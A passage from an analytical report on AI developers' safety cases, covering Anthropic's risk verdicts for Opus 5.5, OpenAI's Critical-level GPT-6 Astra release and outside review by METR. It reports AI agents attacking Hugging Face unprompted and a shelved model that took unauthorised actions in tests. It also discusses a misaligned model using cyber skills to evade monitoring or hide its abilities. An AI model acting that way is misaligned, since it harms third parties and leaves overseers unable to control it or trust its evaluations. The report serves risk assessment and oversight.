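| Novel weapons | Below the threshold | Weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below it still prevent the model from replacing scarce experts | The model did not hide its abilities |
| Known weapons | Capable enough to need safeguards | The safeguards used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are also sufficient here | Nobody steals the model and runs it without them |
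| Automated AI research | Below the threshold | The model is far from replacing researchers and has not doubled the pace of development | The model did not hide its abilities |
| Misalignment | Low | The August assessment still applies to this model | The model cannot use its cyber skills to evade monitoring |
| Cyber offence | No sign of novel offensive capabilities | The safeguards withstand jailbreaks about as well as those on Fable 5.1 | The model does not attack on its own initiative |

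The dependences in the last column are this report's analysis, not Anthropic's. Misalignment appears most often because it could make two inability arguments wrong at once and could lead the model itself to carry out cyberattacks. A rise in the misalignment rating from very low to low should therefore prompt a review of the other verdicts. In the invented model, that rise would increase the loss-of-control estimate and widen the range for weapons and cyber offence.

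The evidence about misalignment was encouraging. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far on the company's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations, and that METR was among the external testers. But even 3,000 simulated tasks without a severe failure would only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,000. A model that performed a million similar tasks a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. Most failures would be harmless, so the developer must also explain in the safety case what stops the rare serious one.

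Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Mythos 5.1 on every cyber offence test in the card. Without the extra safeguards on the public product, it was also the least likely of the tested models to refuse malicious requests in coding and computer use tests. Whether the cyber risk is acceptable therefore depends mostly on those safeguards.

For those filters, Anthropic chose "a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while it worked to make them block fewer harmless requests. The margin is real and inconveniences users, but Anthropic doesn't give its size in the summary. Better filters might let the company narrow the margin without increasing the danger. To justify narrowing it, Anthropic should show that attackers succeed no more often than before, because a drop in wrongly blocked requests isn't evidence of how many attacks get through.

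#### Verdicts by comparison

The verdict on novel weapons also shows how one model's assessment can depend on another's. Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If the assessment of Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the assessment of Opus 5.5 may be wrong for the same reason.

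An earlier comparison shows how quickly a reference can change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, noted that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, the company raised its general rating for misalignment to low. Comparing models saves effort and can be sound, but a developer needs a list of every verdict that relies on a given reference so it can revisit them when the reference changes.

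### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber offence, the highest in its framework, and still released it in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. To conclude from this that the risk is acceptable, one must assume that a dangerous ability does little harm if only trustworthy people can use it.

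That premise is plausible for ordinary criminals, who would have to defeat the filters or get hold of an approved account. But limiting access to a small group doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 approved organisations each had a 0.5% chance per year of losing control of an account. The chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 39%. The developer would also need to show that it could detect the misuse and close the account before an attacker did serious damage. A real safety case would need estimates for each of these steps.

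OpenAI's earlier framework, from 2025, makes the decision harder to assess. According to the SaferAI researchers, it committed the company to halt further development at Critical thresholds, and it detailed the security required for High models but not for Critical ones. A Critical rating can be compatible with release if the remaining risk is low enough. But the 2025 framework didn't say in advance which safeguards would make a Critical model acceptable, so outsiders can't check whether that condition is met.

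The cyber verdict also depends on other risks being controlled. Limiting who may ask for help with an attack doesn't stop a model that attacks without being asked, as OpenAI's own agents did to Hugging Face in July. Account checks also don't protect against theft of the model. In its evaluation, SaferAI gave OpenAI's framework 10% for stating how secure a model must be against theft, the lowest score on that criterion.

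### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI also planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that the company had shelved the release because in internal tests the model sometimes did things it wasn't authorised to do.

Here the developer decided against release because the evidence showed that the model did not reliably obey such limits, which the developer treated as a requirement for release. One failed test was enough, whatever the model's strengths in other areas, as it should be under a rule that every risk must pass. The decision is also the best public evidence that a leading developer will give up a planned product over a risk that has no agreed measure.

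The decision does not specify how reliable a model must be. Staying in scope in 99% of tasks would be poor for a model that manages power stations but might be adequate for one that summarises documents. OpenAI would need to set a figure, with a margin, before it tests the next version. Otherwise a team under pressure to release could decide afterwards that a small improvement is enough.

A model that failed to stay in scope would also weaken the arguments based on containment, limited permissions and restricted access, which all depend on the model not looking for ways around those safeguards. Cancelling a public release doesn't remove the danger from using the model inside the company, and the Code requires a separate justification for that use.

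### Who checks the arguments

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a safety case before training continues. This would move the decision to before release, which makes sense now that models have caused harm during tests. But the proposal would change little if a developer alone could write the case, set the acceptable level of risk and approve the result.

Outside review is becoming more common, but its terms matter. On 20 October, METR published a review of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions didn't change while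 Anthropic reviewed their work. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

A veto can distort the public record even if a company never uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism in advance. If the company does use it, readers can't see the blocked reviews. In the SaferAI evaluation, all twelve companies scored 0% for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the August assessment and included its review. A language model can catch inconsistencies in a long document, but one from the same family as the models being assessed might share their faults or have been trained to favour the company's reasoning.

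The AI Office can demand evidence that a company would not give to a reviewer it hired. But the Office has not yet published a finding that settles whether any developer has justified its overall systemic risk under Measure 4.1. Until it does, companies can't tell whether judging each of four risks "low" and listing benefits would be enough.
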